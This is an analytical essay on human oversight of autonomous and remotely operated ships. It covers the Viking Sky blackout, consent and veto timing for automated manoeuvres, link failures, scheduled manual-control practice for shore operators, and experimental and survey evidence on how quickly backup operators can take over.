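The cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost its generators in a storm in 2019, blacked out and nearly ran aground. Porathe thinks the automation should have asked the crew before shutting down the engines. He would have given them a "Defer engine shutdown" option and kept the oil pressure and cylinder temperatures on display. The case involved engine automation on a ship with engineers in the control room, so it is weak evidence of how an operator ashore would handle a proposed turn. Porathe's account also predates the final accident report by about a year.

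The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA) published that report, *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway*, in March 2024. NSIA found that three generators shut down, not four as Porathe had assumed. The fourth was already out of service with a failed turbocharger. The other three had too little lubricating oil in their tanks. As the ship rolled and pitched, the oil moved away from the suction pipes, the pipes drew in air and the oil pressure dropped.

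Each engine's protection system was set to shut the engine down after four seconds of low oil pressure, a delay meant to keep brief, harmless dips from stopping it. Porathe blamed the engine's designers for forcing the shutdown, but the rules of the ship's classification society, Lloyd's Register, required a shutdown at low oil pressure. Four seconds is also far too short for the operator to approve or veto a shutdown.

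The crew could have used a deferral option only if they had set it before the pressure dropped, and it might not have saved them. The engine manufacturer told NSIA that exposing the suction pipe to air even briefly could severely damage an engine. An engine that kept running might have carried the ship to sheltered water or been destroyed on the way. The shutdown at least left the crew with engines they could restart. One was supplying power again 24 minutes after the blackout, and both propulsion motors were working after 39 minutes.

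A better moment to involve the engineers came at 13:37, eight minutes before the first shutdown and 21 minutes before the blackout, when one generator signalled low oil pressure and began to shed load to the others. The engineer on watch acknowledged the alarms, and they cleared within a minute.

Suppose the screen had instead shown that this engine would stop if the pressure fell further, and had proposed pumping in more oil. The ship's transfer pump could move 10 cubic metres an hour, or about 1.3 cubic metres in eight minutes. The tank held about 3 cubic metres, by the crew's measurement that day. NSIA found in simulations that the accident would probably not have happened if the crew had filled the tanks to the manufacturer's highest recommended level. Nobody knows whether an extra 1.3 cubic metres in one tank would have been enough, but the engineers would have had a specific proposal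 and time to act on it.

They might have dismissed it anyway. The same generator had signalled a low oil level four times that morning, and the engineers on watch had acknowledged each alarm and done nothing further. The engine crew had gradually stopped trusting the level sensors. About 150 audible alarms had sounded in the four hours before noon, and the system gave engine oil no higher priority than the temperature of the swimming pool. NSIA recommended a user-centred review of the alarm system. The engineers would probably have clicked through a request for approval just as quickly if it had arrived among 150 other messages.

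The final report therefore weakens Porathe's conclusion that the automation should have asked the crew before shutting down the engines. It better supports giving the crew an earlier message that states what the machine will do next and what they can still do about it.

### Ten minutes in open water

Ships are slow compared with aircraft, so there is more time to consult the operator. Lynch and colleagues point out that ships also respond slowly, so decisions have to be made earlier. How much time is left for consultation depends on the encounter.

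Take two ships meeting head-on in the open sea at 12 knots each. The gap closes at 24 knots, or 0.4 nautical miles a minute. If the automated ship detects the other at 6 miles and must turn by the time they are 2 miles apart, the time available is

(6 − 2) ÷ 0.4 = 10 minutes

An operator ashore who takes two minutes to get oriented still has eight minutes to decide. Requiring the operator's consent is therefore feasible here, but only if the system has a default action for when no answer comes. At 2 miles the ships are five minutes from collision, and a ship that kept waiting for approval would hold its course until they collided. A veto is the better fit because the system acts unless the operator objects.

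However, the veto period should be shorter than ten minutes. The COLREGs call for early and substantial action, and the officer on the other ship cannot see the countdown. Waiting also reduces the passing distance. If the automated ship turns 30 degrees to starboard at 4 miles and the other holds its course, they pass about a mile apart, compared with about half a mile if it turns at 2 miles. A five-minute countdown ends at 4 miles, which gives the operator time to check the radar and object without making the ship turn late.

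A message for this encounter might read:

> A ship is 6 miles ahead on the opposite course. The ships will collide in 15 minutes if neither turns. Rule 14 requires both ships to turn to starboard. This ship will turn 30° to starboard in 5 minutes unless you choose another action. The expected passing distance is 1 mile if the other ship holds its course. The other options are to turn now or to make a larger turn. Radar matches the other ship's position broadcasts. Visibility is good.

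Zhang and colleagues want such systems to present the decision, the reasoning behind it and the alternatives. The operator also needs to know when the ship will act and what it will do if nobody answers, as Porathe's display shows. The message above adds the expected result and the assumption behind it, because the operator can check those most easily. If the other ship starts turning to port, the expected passing distance is wrong and the proposal is out of date. The system should then replace the message and should not count earlier approval as approval of the new plan.

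Most of this information should be shown graphically. Porathe wants the operator to understand the situation at a glance and warns against showing more than the decision requires. A planned track drawn on the chart replaces several of the sentences above and would have been the quickest way to show the mistake about the tug and barge.

### Twenty-three seconds in a harbour

Now suppose a small automated ferry is crossing a harbour at 5 knots and a motorboat is coming straight at it at 20. They close at 25 knots, or about 12.9 metres a second. If the ferry detects the boat at 500 metres and must act by 200, the time available is

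(500 − 200) ÷ 12.9 ≈ 23 seconds

In that time, the message has to reach the control room, the operator has to notice and read it, find the motorboat on the camera picture and decide, and the answer has to get back to the ferry. An operator already watching the boat might manage it, but one looking at another vessel almost certainly would not. Porathe intends his display for decisions one to ten minutes ahead and would leave anything quicker entirely to the system.

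Slowing the ferry before consulting the operator does not help much either. Even if the ferry could stop instantly, the motorboat would cover the 300 metres in about 29 seconds, giving the operator only six more seconds. Neither consent nor a veto suits this manoeuvre, so if a person is to authorise it, they have to do so before the motorboat appears.

An operator can do this by approving a route or a whole crossing in advance. Besides the track and speed, the approved plan could cover how far the ferry may leave the track, on which side it should pass small boats, when it should stop instead, and where it should wait if the quay is occupied. The ferry can then respond to the motorboat at once, within limits the operator has accepted. On the *Korsvika*, pressing "AUTO CROSS" approves the track but no avoiding action.

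Advance approval works best where traffic is predictable. Porathe suggests that autonomous ships may need traffic separation, exchange of planned routes between ships, or "moving havens", which are reserved slots that travel with the ships. Each makes it more likely that a plan approved at the quay will still be suitable midway through the crossing.

The drawback is that the operator has less to do when each approval covers a longer period. Someone who approves a 45-minute crossing with one click and hears nothing more until docking is only a backup for that time. The designer can shorten these periods by having the vessel wait for consent to the next stage at places where it can wait safely, such as the quay before departure, the edge of the main shipping channel and a point just off the far quay. Waiting there delays the crossing only a little, so a slow answer does no harm. The *Korsvika*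 already has one such point, just before docking.

Porathe's design for a small passenger ferry in Trondheim could support this arrangement. One column lists the routine steps of the crossing with the estimated time for each, and in his example docking begins in 39 seconds. A separate panel lets the operator stop the ferry and hold it in position, or let it drift with the current to help someone in the water. The operator already knows the docking procedure and needs to check only whether anything is different this time. Thirty-nine seconds may be enough to notice a kayak beside the quay and press stop, but it is too short to study an unfamiliar encounter.

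Between these waiting points, the operator can veto the vessel's plan in encounters that develop over several minutes, and the vessel can act within limits approved in advance in those that develop in seconds. The operator then makes decisions fairly regularly without having to answer in 23 seconds.

### When the link fails

A lost connection most obviously affects consent, because the operator's approval cannot arrive and a ship that strictly followed the rule would do nothing. That is fine off a quay, but in the head-on encounter it would mean holding course towards the other ship. Any ship that operates under consent away from a safe waiting place therefore still needs to be able to act alone, which Porathe requires of unmanned ships anyway.

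If the link to shore fails under a veto arrangement, the ship keeps working, but the operator's objection cannot reach it. The ship may turn at the end of the countdown as if the operator had agreed, although nobody ashore saw the proposal. A designer can reduce this problem by having the control room automatically confirm that each message has appeared on the screen. Without that confirmation, the ship can switch to more cautious limits, for example by turning earlier or leaving more room. The confirmation shows only that the message arrived, so the centre still needs another way to know that somebody is at the desk.

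Delays matter as well as complete failures. If a message takes five seconds to travel each way, the operator loses ten seconds out of ten minutes in the open-sea encounter, but ten seconds out of 23 in the harbour. The picture the operator sees is also five seconds old, and in that time the motorboat and the ferry have come 64 metres closer together.

For short interruptions in the link to the ship, Porathe proposes a "digital twin", a copy of the ship's decision system that runs in the control room on the same data. When the link drops, the copy continues from the last known situation and shows the operator what the ship is probably doing. It may still receive some position broadcasts from nearby ships, relayed by other vessels or coastal radio stations. The simulation soon goes out of date, and the operator cannot stop a turn it shows while the link is down. The twin would mainly help when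 the link returns, because an operator who has followed the simulation can look for where the real ship acted differently.

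## The case for scheduled periods of remote manual control

An operator who approves every turn for a year may come to know the traffic well without ever steering the vessel. Approving turns gives the operator practice in judging where the vessel should go, but not in handling it, such as knowing how early to slow down or how far the wind will push the stern. Supporters of scheduled manual control want operators to steer by hand in planned periods, so that they have recent practice if they must take over in an emergency.

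Takeovers tend to happen when the system has failed or can't handle the conditions. The person taking over should have recent experience of handling the same vessel through the same interface. Each of these requirements rules out people who might otherwise seem qualified. A captain with twenty years on tankers has not handled this particular ferry. A navigator who steered it from the bridge until last spring has never stopped it from a desk using cameras. An operator who learned to do that two years ago but has only monitored the ferry since may have lost the skill. The case for scheduled manual control assumes that regular handling preserves the skill, which experiments need to test.

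### Ninety days or five years

Aviation has the clearest rule on recent experience. *Pilot qualification*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings within the preceding 90 days in the type of aeroplane they are to fly. They may use an approved simulator, but only if they fly it as in normal flight, without repositioning the aeroplane. A pilot who falls short must make three take-offs and landings under a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and a landing from an instrument approach to the lowest permitted limits.

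A parallel rule for smaller commercial operators, *Pilot qualifications* in the eCFR, requires a captain carrying passengers to have made the three take-offs and landings as "sole manipulator of the flight controls". The airline rule does not specify who must be moving the controls.

Beyond these minimums, regulators mostly encourage manual flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises airlines, in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), to let pilots fly by hand when conditions permit, at times for the whole departure and arrival. It leaves the decision to the captain and warns against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA adds that airlines need a policy for pilots returning from an absence and another for the extra pilots on long flights, who get little time at the controls. The European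 regulator, EASA, is more cautious. It supports practice in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) but wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may do it on commercial flights.

At sea, the nearest equivalent is dynamic positioning (DP), in which a computer controls the thrusters to hold a vessel's position and heading. The Nautical Institute's *Certification and Accreditation Standard* (2026) requires DP operators to renew their certificates every five years. Operators with at least 150 days of DP work in that time must either pass an exam and complete professional development or take a revalidation course. Those with fewer days must take the course. A day counts only if it includes at least two hours on DP watch. The Institute's chief executive said the exam and professional development would "help ensure skills don't fade", according to OE Digital's *The Nautical Institute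 Launches New Requirements for DP Certifications* (2023).

The Institute also has a certificate for people who operate DP vessels from shore. Holders need 300 hours of remote work in five years to keep it. Even a certified offshore DP operator must take an extra course and log 120 hours in a remote operation centre to qualify, because time on board does not count. This is good evidence that experience on the bridge does not fully carry over to remote operation.

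The 300-hour renewal requirement is weaker support for steering by hand. In its notes on remote training time, the Nautical Institute accepts only hours when the vessel is in fully automatic DP mode. If it applies the same definition at renewal, an operator could log all 300 hours without using a joystick.

| Role | Minimum recent experience | Period | Must it be by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airline pilot | 3 take-offs and landings in type | 90 days | Not specified |
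| Captain carrying passengers, smaller US operator | 3 take-offs and 3 landings | 90 days | Yes |
| DP operator on board | 150 days, plus exam and professional development or a course | 5 years | No |
| Remote DP operator | 300 hours | 5 years | No |

The five-year periods are also too long for this purpose. An operator could do all 300 hours in the first year, none in the next four, and still renew. That may be reasonable for a professional certificate, but renewal doesn't show that the operator is ready to take over tonight. A ferry owner would do better to copy the form of the 90-day rule, though not necessarily its number.

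The classification society DNV has written guidance for remote operators more generally. DNV-ST-0324, *Competence of remote control centre operators* (August 2021 edition), describes their tasks in monitoring and controlling vessels and identifies a base set of competencies. DNV-RP-0323, *Certification scheme for remote control centre operators* (2021), covers assessment, recertification and how operators retain their competence. DNV allows relevant experience from other industries to replace time in the control centre, case by case. That may be sensible for recruitment, but an operator recruited this way would still need practice on the vessel they will control.

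### What ferry crews already do

Crews on automated car ferries steer by hand for training, though not always to stay in practice. On the six ferries that Aalberg and colleagues visited, a new navigator typically needed 20 to 30 hours of familiarisation before sailing alone. One captain said new navigators had to master autopilot, automatic crossing and manual sailing in that time. The shipping company had not asked for this. "We have decided it here on board," the captain said. The researchers also watched a trainee make crossings with and without the automatic system.

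Aalberg and colleagues think this training increases safety margins, but they report no similar routine for qualified navigators. Some of those navigators still get practice because they take manual control near the quay. The regular manual crossings on the *Korsvika* and those planned for *Bastø Fosen VI* are clearer examples of planned practice.

On the six ferries, much depended on the captain's judgement. One captain told Aalberg and colleagues that the crew sat newcomers at the controls and watched how fast they learned. Only one of the three routes required a formal course before navigators used the automatic systems. Such informal training can work when an experienced captain stands beside the trainee and can feel the ferry move. A control centre ashore would have to put much more of its training in writing.

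### What to practise, and on what

Practice on the live vessel includes the real current, thrusters and link delay. A simulator can add engine failures and storms that nobody would arrange with passengers on board. Owners have good reason to use both, as the FAA recommends for pilots. The simulator should have the same desk, camera views and delay as the real system. The airline rule against repositioning is also worth copying, because an operator who has lined up badly for the quay should have to deal with the consequences.

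At a remote desk, using a joystick is closer to steering by hand than setting waypoints or entering a heading and speed. On the joystick Porathe describes, pressing the top button suspends automatic operation, turning the stick changes the heading, and tilting it moves the ship forward, back or sideways. A computer still works out what each thruster must do. The Nautical Institute's emergency ship-handling course has students transfer from dynamic positioning to joystick control, and then to controlling the thrusters individually.

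The owner should decide which of these to practise by going through the possible failures. If the route planner fails, heading-and-speed commands may be enough. If the computer behind the joystick fails, practice with that joystick won't help, and the operator needs either direct control of the thrusters or a vessel that can stop safely without help.

### When to practise, and who watches

Scheduling manual control at fixed times, such as every Tuesday morning, is easy to plan, but a few windy Tuesdays can leave an operator without practice for a month. Requiring it on a share of crossings, such as one in ten, adjusts the amount of practice to the traffic but may give most of it to whoever works the quiet shifts. Scheduling it when an operator has gone a set number of days without steering fits the argument best, because it depends on how recently each individual has practiced.

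The FAA's warning about quotas applies here. An operator who needs one more manual crossing before Friday may steer in fog to get it. A minimum is safer if the operator can choose which crossing to use and a missed minimum leads to supervised practice rather than a reprimand. Ocean Autonomy's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?* raises the concern that contracts may penalise operators for taking control. If they do, it matters that scheduling gives operators a normal reason to take control.

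New operators could start in calm weather and daylight, then add darkness, a crosswind and heavier traffic one at a time. The FAA lists similar factors for pilots to weigh, along with fatigue, crew experience and the condition of the aircraft.

During practice, a second operator should watch and be able to return the ferry to automatic control. The automation can also stay on in the background and step in if the ferry gets too close to another vessel or approaches the quay too fast. The system then acts as the operator's backup, which reverses their usual roles. Its limits should let operators learn to correct small deviations themselves, while leaving the system enough room to recover if they don't.

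The automation must be ready to take over if the link fails, because a ferry steered from shore would then have no helmsman. In a study of remote inland shipping, the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN concluded that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can keep it in a safe position or on a safe track.

### A timetable for one ferry

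Suppose a ferry makes 12 crossings in each of two daily shifts, and two operators ashore work each shift so that one can watch while the other steers. A 30-day month then has 120 operator shifts, and if each operator works 15 of them, the roster needs eight people. Following the *Korsvika*'s example, each operator steers by hand once a shift.

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Crossings per shift | 12 |
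| Crossings per month | 720 |
| Operators on the roster | 8 |
| Manual crossings per shift | 2 |
| Manual crossings per month | 120, or one in six |
| Manual crossings per operator per month | 15 |

Of the 15 practice crossings planned for each operator every month, perhaps ten could be in easy conditions, three in darkness and two in stronger wind. If weather or traffic rules out a third of them, each operator still gets ten. A simulator session every three months could cover engine failures and lost cameras.

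The monthly average does not show how long an operator goes between turns at steering. An operator who works 15 days on and 15 off goes half the month without steering, and a holiday can extend the gap to six weeks. The owner could require anyone who has not steered for 30 days to make an observed crossing before standing watch alone.

This schedule is generous compared with the airline rule of three take-offs and landings in 90 days. To match that rule, each operator would need only one manual crossing a month, counting a departure and a docking as equivalent to a take-off and a landing. That comes to eight crossings out of 720, or about 1%. The aviation rules don't show whether a ferry operator needs one crossing a month, fifteen or some number in between.

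Most owners also wouldn't want to pay for two operators per ferry, though the second could watch other ferries between practice periods. If those ferries handle differently, each operator needs practice on each type. US regulators can relax the 90-day rule for aircraft they designate as related, and a ferry owner could similarly let practice on one sister ship count for another.

### The risk added by practice

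One objection is that the owner bought the automation partly to reduce human error, and manual practice reintroduces some of it. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA, recommends that airlines formally assess the risks of practising manual handling on ordinary flights.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends partly on how much practice there is. Let *s* be the share of crossings made by hand, and *k* the accident risk of such a crossing relative to an automatic one. Let *q* be the share of accidents on automatic crossings that come from botched takeovers, and *c* the fraction of those that practice prevents. Practice lowers the total risk if

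(1 − s) × q × c > s × (k − 1)

Suppose steering by hand is twice as risky and botched takeovers cause half the accidents on automatic crossings. If operators steer one crossing in six by hand, the practice must prevent more than 40% of the takeover accidents to reduce accidents overall. If they steer one in 90, the airline-style minimum, it needs to prevent only a little over 2%. These inputs are invented, but the example suggests that a little practice is easy to justify and that a generous schedule needs real evidence.

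Owners can reduce *k* by choosing calm conditions and keeping a second operator and the automation on hand. They can also measure how well operators handle the practice. EASA wants airlines to track the number, size and pattern of deviations during manual flying and use the results to adjust their policies. A ferry company could log docking speeds, distances from the planned track and how close the ferry came to other vessels.

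### What an operator can learn from a desk

An operator steering from shore does not feel the ferry roll or hear the thrusters strain. Supporters of scheduled manual control can reply that these cues will also be missing in a real takeover, so operators should get used to working without them. This is a good argument for practising at the desk rather than on the bridge, but practice will not let an operator respond to a roll that the desk does not show. The navigator Robin took over from the *Korsvika*'s automation because passengers might fall. To make the same decision, an operator ashore would need a motion display, or at least sound from the vessel.

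Operators who practise only in calm weather may not be prepared for harder conditions. The FAA notes that many of the manoeuvres pilots must fly by hand are familiar and repetitive, and may not measure their skill in other situations. It also finds that errors in manual flying during abnormal events often involve thinking as well as handling. A ferry operator, for example, could hold the vessel steady but fail to work out which thruster has stopped.

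Graded difficulty helps, but the hardest cases have to be practised in the simulator, preferably without warning. The Nautical Institute's emergency course gives some idea of what to include. Students lose thrusters or generators, hold the vessel in one place with its heading within ten degrees, and then move it sideways away from danger. The course lasts at least 32 hours, normally with 20 or more in the simulator, so it can supplement short, regular practice but is too long to repeat every month.

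Porathe questions whether a completely manual mode is even possible for remote operators who have long since lost their ship-handling skills, and answers "Probably not". He thinks it may be safer for them to give the ship a heading and speed or drag its waypoints, for example to avoid a group of fishing boats.

His doubt concerns people who have already lost the skill, and a schedule is meant to prevent that loss. The objection is still serious for a centre that starts practice only after years of monitoring, or that hires operators who have never handled a ship. Those operators would need proper training first, because one crossing a month can only maintain skill they already have. Porathe's alternative may also suit many takeovers better than full manual control. In that case, operators should spend most of their practice setting headings and moving waypoints, and the owner should not count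 on them to work the thrusters in an emergency.

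## Can a backup operator take over in time?

Joystick practice helps in an emergency only if the operator takes control in time. Under constrained autonomy, a backup operator is acceptable where the response deadline, D, is longer than the operator's maximum response time, R. Designers have mostly estimated R from experience on conventional ships. A few researchers have since tried to measure how quickly people take over, or have at least asked captains about it, and their results pose problems for both supporters and critics of the backup role.

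### Two boats in a canal

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, put 32 people in charge of a simulated *milliAmpere2*, a small passenger ferry that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. Half were licensed navigators and half regularly played video games. Each had to intervene twice, first when the automation detected a danger and handed over control, and then when they had to notice the danger themselves.

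The researchers varied four other conditions. Participants monitored for 5 or 30 minutes before the danger arose, supervised one ferry or three, had 20 or 60 seconds to act, and worked with or without a decision support system. They performed worse with three ferries, with less time to act and without decision support. Longer monitoring bored them but only slightly affected their performance. Neither the navigators nor the gamers outperformed the other group.

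*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) analyses the collisions in the same experiment. The simulated ferry was 8.4 metres long and crossed a canal at 3 knots. When another boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop and let it pass. In the test scenario, stopping left the ferry in the path of a second boat coming along the canal at about 5 knots. The second boat hit the ferry unless the participant pressed a button for manual control and steered clear with a joystick.

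The 20 or 60 seconds began when the second boat, about 50 or 150 metres away, set off on its collision course. In some runs the screen displayed a request for the participant to take over. Veitch and colleagues seem to call this request decision support, so "without decision support" probably means that nothing alerted the participant to the danger.

With 60 seconds, every participant took control before the collision, even with three ferries and no message. With 20 seconds, the share who managed it varied a great deal:

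| 20-second window | Message asking the participant to take over | No message |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, fewer than ten other boats | 100% | 75% |
| Three ferries, fifteen other boats | 75% | 0% |

Cheng and colleagues tested each factor's effect on takeover time and reported p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the factor has no effect, so a small value is evidence of an effect. The length of the window had the clearest effect (p < 0.0001), followed by the message (p = 0.007) and the number of ferries (p = 0.035). Cheng and colleagues did not publish average takeover times in seconds, which would have been more useful to a designer estimating R.

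The percentages in the table look more precise than they are. The 32 participants were spread over eight combinations, an average of four in each, so "75%" may mean three people out of four. Participants with three ferries also had more traffic to watch, so the effect of the number of ferries can't be separated from the effect of traffic. But the overall pattern is plausible and doesn't depend on any single cell.

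It also casts doubt on one of Fjørtoft and Rødseth's example response times, which was under 10 seconds for a person overseeing the automation. The participants were at the controls watching the screens, yet some of those with three ferries still needed more than 20 seconds after the danger arose, despite the message. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Shyshova and colleagues on highly automated inland vessels, in which takeovers could be expected to need more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

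### Having control and knowing what to do

Pressing a button takes a second and requires no understanding of the traffic, so Cheng and colleagues also checked where the two boats were when the participant pressed it. They counted a takeover as adequate if both boats were still further away than the combined length of the ferry and one boat, about 15 metres. Using a statistical model, they estimated the chance of an adequate takeover at 69% with the 60-second window and 20% with the 20-second window. Everyone with 60 seconds acted before the collision, but in about three out of ten cases a boat was already within that distance.

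This criterion is rather strict. The ferry had just stopped to let the first boat go by, so a participant who pressed the button while that boat was passing would fail even if they understood the situation perfectly.

Participants' use of the controls is more informative. Ten sessions ended in a collision before the participant had taken control, and three ended in a collision afterwards. According to the model, an operator who has taken control in time still has a 13% chance of a collision. The chance of a fully adequate performance, which required having a plan, following it and keeping both boats more than 15 metres away throughout, is only 12%. In the remaining 75% of cases, the operator avoids a collision but does not meet all these requirements.

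The scenario shows why an operator can take longer to understand the situation than to reach the controls. The ferry had correctly stopped for the first boat, but stopping had put it in danger. An operator who glanced at the screen would have seen a stationary ferry and a boat passing safely in front of it, so the system would have appeared to be working properly. An operator who took control but kept the ferry where it was, thinking it was safe there, would have had the same collision as one who did nothing.

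Many automated ferries use a standstill as their minimum risk condition. In this canal, the standstill caused the accident, so a designer cannot assume that stopping will always give the operator time to take over.

### Navigators, gamers and boredom

Cheng and colleagues found no detectable difference between navigators and gamers in takeover time (p = 0.99) or anything else they measured, although 11 of the 16 navigators held the highest class of Norwegian certificate, which lets them command a ship of any size. This casts doubt on the idea that a backup needs years of seamanship. In an earlier version of the main paper, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported an advantage for gamers under some combinations of workload and decision support, but the published version does not include that claim.

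With 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Steering a small ferry at 3 knots with a joystick and a screen is also closer to a video game than to most of what a ship's captain does. The result does fit the Nautical Institute's refusal to count time on board towards its certificate for remote operators. The experiment is little help in judging scheduled manual control, because the researchers trained all the participants on the simulator before the test and nobody was out of practice.

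Monitoring time had no clear effect on takeover time (p = 0.16), although critics of the backup role would expect people to do worse after half an hour of watching. Among participants who had 20 seconds and took control before the collision, half of those who had watched for 30 minutes then kept both boats at a safe distance, compared with none of those who had watched for 5 minutes. With so few runs, this difference is probably due to chance, but it isn't evidence that boredom did harm. The 2023 version mentions an effect of monitoring time in combination with time pressure, so there may be a small effect when operators have little time to take over.

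Thirty minutes is a short wait, however. The researchers chose it because earlier work suggested that people stay vigilant for about 5 minutes and probably lose vigilance after 20 to 30. The longer condition therefore ended at about the time vigilance is expected to fail.

The researchers also required participants to keep watching the screens and made sure they could see and hear the request to take over. These precautions are sensible in an experiment about decisions, but they exclude cases where the operator has stopped looking or misses the alarm. Participants would also have expected something to happen, and by the second event each had already seen the automation get into difficulty once.

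A real operator has much less reason to expect trouble. An operator ashore who works fifteen ten-hour shifts a month and has to take over once in six months waits 900 hours for the event, 1,800 times as long as the bored participants in Trondheim. Over those months the operator learns that the ferry nearly always manages without help, finds other things to do during the shift, and may have forgotten how the joystick responds. The operator also gets to know the canal and its regular traffic, which should help. The experiment cannot show which of these effects is larger, even if it ran for an hour instead of half an hour.

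### Captains called from their cabins

The participants in Trondheim had the controls in front of them, unlike a captain asleep below an empty bridge. The best available evidence on the sleeping captain is still the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, in which captains estimated that they need about three minutes to reach the bridge and understand an emergency. Wróbel and colleagues also asked them to recall two particular calls and compare the time they had needed with the time available.

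In their most recent emergency, they needed 3.2 minutes on average and had 10.3 minutes available. In the most stressful call of their careers, they needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1, which still left an average margin of five minutes. This is encouraging for proposals to leave the bridge unattended in mid-ocean.

However, the slowest captain, at 10 minutes, would have been too late for the average stressful call. Captains whose ships hit something may also be less willing to answer a questionnaire about it.

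Captains took about as long to respond to the most stressful calls as to the others. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that captains cannot tell how urgent a call is until they arrive, so they hurry equally every time. If so, a designer cannot count on R getting shorter when D does. Experience didn't seem to help either, as its correlation with the time captains said they needed was practically zero (−0.007).

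An operator ashore can reach the controls almost immediately, but could take longer than the captains did to understand the situation. The captains had help from the officer on watch, which they found more useful than the bridge alarms. An operator taking over an uncrewed ship has only the alarms, so subtracting the walk from the captains' three minutes doesn't give a reliable estimate for an operator ashore.

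The ship's speed also matters. Nine captains put their emergency response time at five minutes, and eight of them had last served on container ships, which are fast. At 18 knots, a ship travels 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes. If another ship is approaching head-on at the same speed, the distance between them shrinks by 3 nautical miles before the captain is ready to make a decision.

Avoiding a collision was the most common reason for a stressful call to the captain, although captains have done it many times. Wróbel and colleagues think these calls may have been stressful because the officers on watch made them too late.

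### When the operator has to fetch someone else

An operator in a shore centre made the same mistake. In *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015), four master mariners and a ship's engineer spent two days working in a prototype of the MUNIN project's control room. They took turns as operator, captain and engineer in five scenarios. Two involved engine faults, one heavy weather, and one a ship that failed to give way. In the last, the captain had to steer through a channel to an anchorage and hand the ship to a crew who had come aboard.

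The shore-based operator monitored each ship through a panel of green, yellow and red flags. An operator who needed help had to ask a supervisor, who would then call the captain or the engineer. For precise manoeuvring, the operator and captain were expected to go to a separate room with a joystick and a projected chart.

In the collision scenario, the operator believed he could deal with the other ship himself and admitted afterwards, "I called the captain late". The captain was supposed to make the final decision but knew nothing about the encounter, and had to work out what was happening from the operator's account and the shared screens. There was no rule for when the operator had to ask for help. Elsewhere in the trials, an operator who was doing several tasks at once missed an alarm. Some alarms came too late because their thresholds were badly chosen, and others did not come at all.

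Man and colleagues published no response times or error rates. Their five participants had about two hours to learn unfinished software that sometimes malfunctioned, and the missed and late alarms may be due to that prototype. The late call to the captain is harder to attribute to the software, because better screens won't necessarily stop a confident officer from trying to solve the problem alone.

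In a centre organised like this, R has to cover the whole sequence in which the operator notices the alarm, investigates, decides to ask for help and explains the problem, and the captain then gets oriented. The Trondheim experiment covered only the response of a single person at a single desk. A centre can shorten the sequence by letting the operator act without permission, or by fixing in advance when the operator must call. Man and colleagues also recommend setting alarms to go off earlier ashore than on a bridge, and showing how a situation is developing as well as how serious it already is.

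### A passenger in the water

On a passenger ferry, a quick takeover may solve only part of the problem. Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, staged emergencies on MF *Estelle*, which normally carries one operator and up to 24 passengers. To simulate control from shore, they covered the bridge windows and left the operator inside with camera images, a chart with sensor data and the thruster controls. First a dummy went overboard. Then a simulated battery fire forced the two remaining passengers to evacuate, and finally the operator lost control of the ferry and it drifted towards an obstacle.

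The study did not test takeover time, because the operator was at the controls from the start and had been briefed on the scenarios. The critical delay was the wait for someone who could physically help. The participating firefighters estimated that a rescue boat would need about 15 minutes to reach the ferry, or up to 45 if its crew were busy elsewhere.

Until then, the operator could hold the ferry near the dummy, but a passenger had to throw the lifebuoy. The firefighters also wanted somebody on board to keep pointing at the person in the water. The passengers in the exercise were researchers, and real passengers might panic or film the scene instead of helping. The fire-suppression system below deck cannot yet be started from shore.

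The operator felt calmer than when acting as captain in safety drills on board, and thought the distance could make it easier to think clearly. But it could also make an emergency feel like a video game if the displays did not convey its urgency. At the busiest moments the operator was watching the ferry while handling the radio, the rescue services and the passengers, and described this as "too many external links". The operator had only one ferry to watch, the weather was good, and there was hardly any other traffic.

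When the ferry drifted, the operator could still drop the anchor remotely, but this would have been impossible if the link had failed completely. In its study of remote inland shipping, MARIN regards total loss of connection as a critical concern until proven otherwise.

### Which vessels leave enough time

For collisions, these results support a rough guide to who could serve as a backup. The boundaries are judgements based on small studies, and a cautious designer would raise them.

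| Time from detection to the response deadline | Who could serve as a backup | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 seconds | Nobody | Fast motorboat close to a harbour ferry |
| 20 to 60 seconds | An operator already watching that vessel, with an alert, and even then not reliably | Small ferry in a city canal |
| Several minutes | An operator ashore who can act without fetching a captain | Ship in light coastal traffic |
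| Well over 10 minutes | A captain on call elsewhere on board | Ore carrier in mid-ocean |

The case for a backup operator is strongest on the open ocean. The head-on encounter worked out earlier leaves about ten minutes to respond, and the captains in the survey remembered having eight to ten. An operator ashore should be able to take over in that time. A sleeping captain usually could too, but the slowest could not, so a ship with an empty bridge needs either sensors that detect other ships from further away or somebody ashore who can act until the captain arrives.

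Whether a backup operator can take over in time on a fjord crossing like the *Korsvika*'s depends on what the system can detect. The present system does not detect other craft, so it cannot call anyone to deal with them. With better sensors, a backup ashore might have enough time to deal with another ship but probably not with a pleasure boat that turns suddenly.

The critics' argument is strongest for city canals and busy harbours. The ferry must be able to handle the second boat as well as the first, because a backup who is also watching other vessels will often take over too late. An operator who approves manoeuvres might do better, but none of these researchers tested one. The message in Trondheim helped, which suggests that warning the operator is valuable, but it came when the danger arose, not before the ferry decided to stop.

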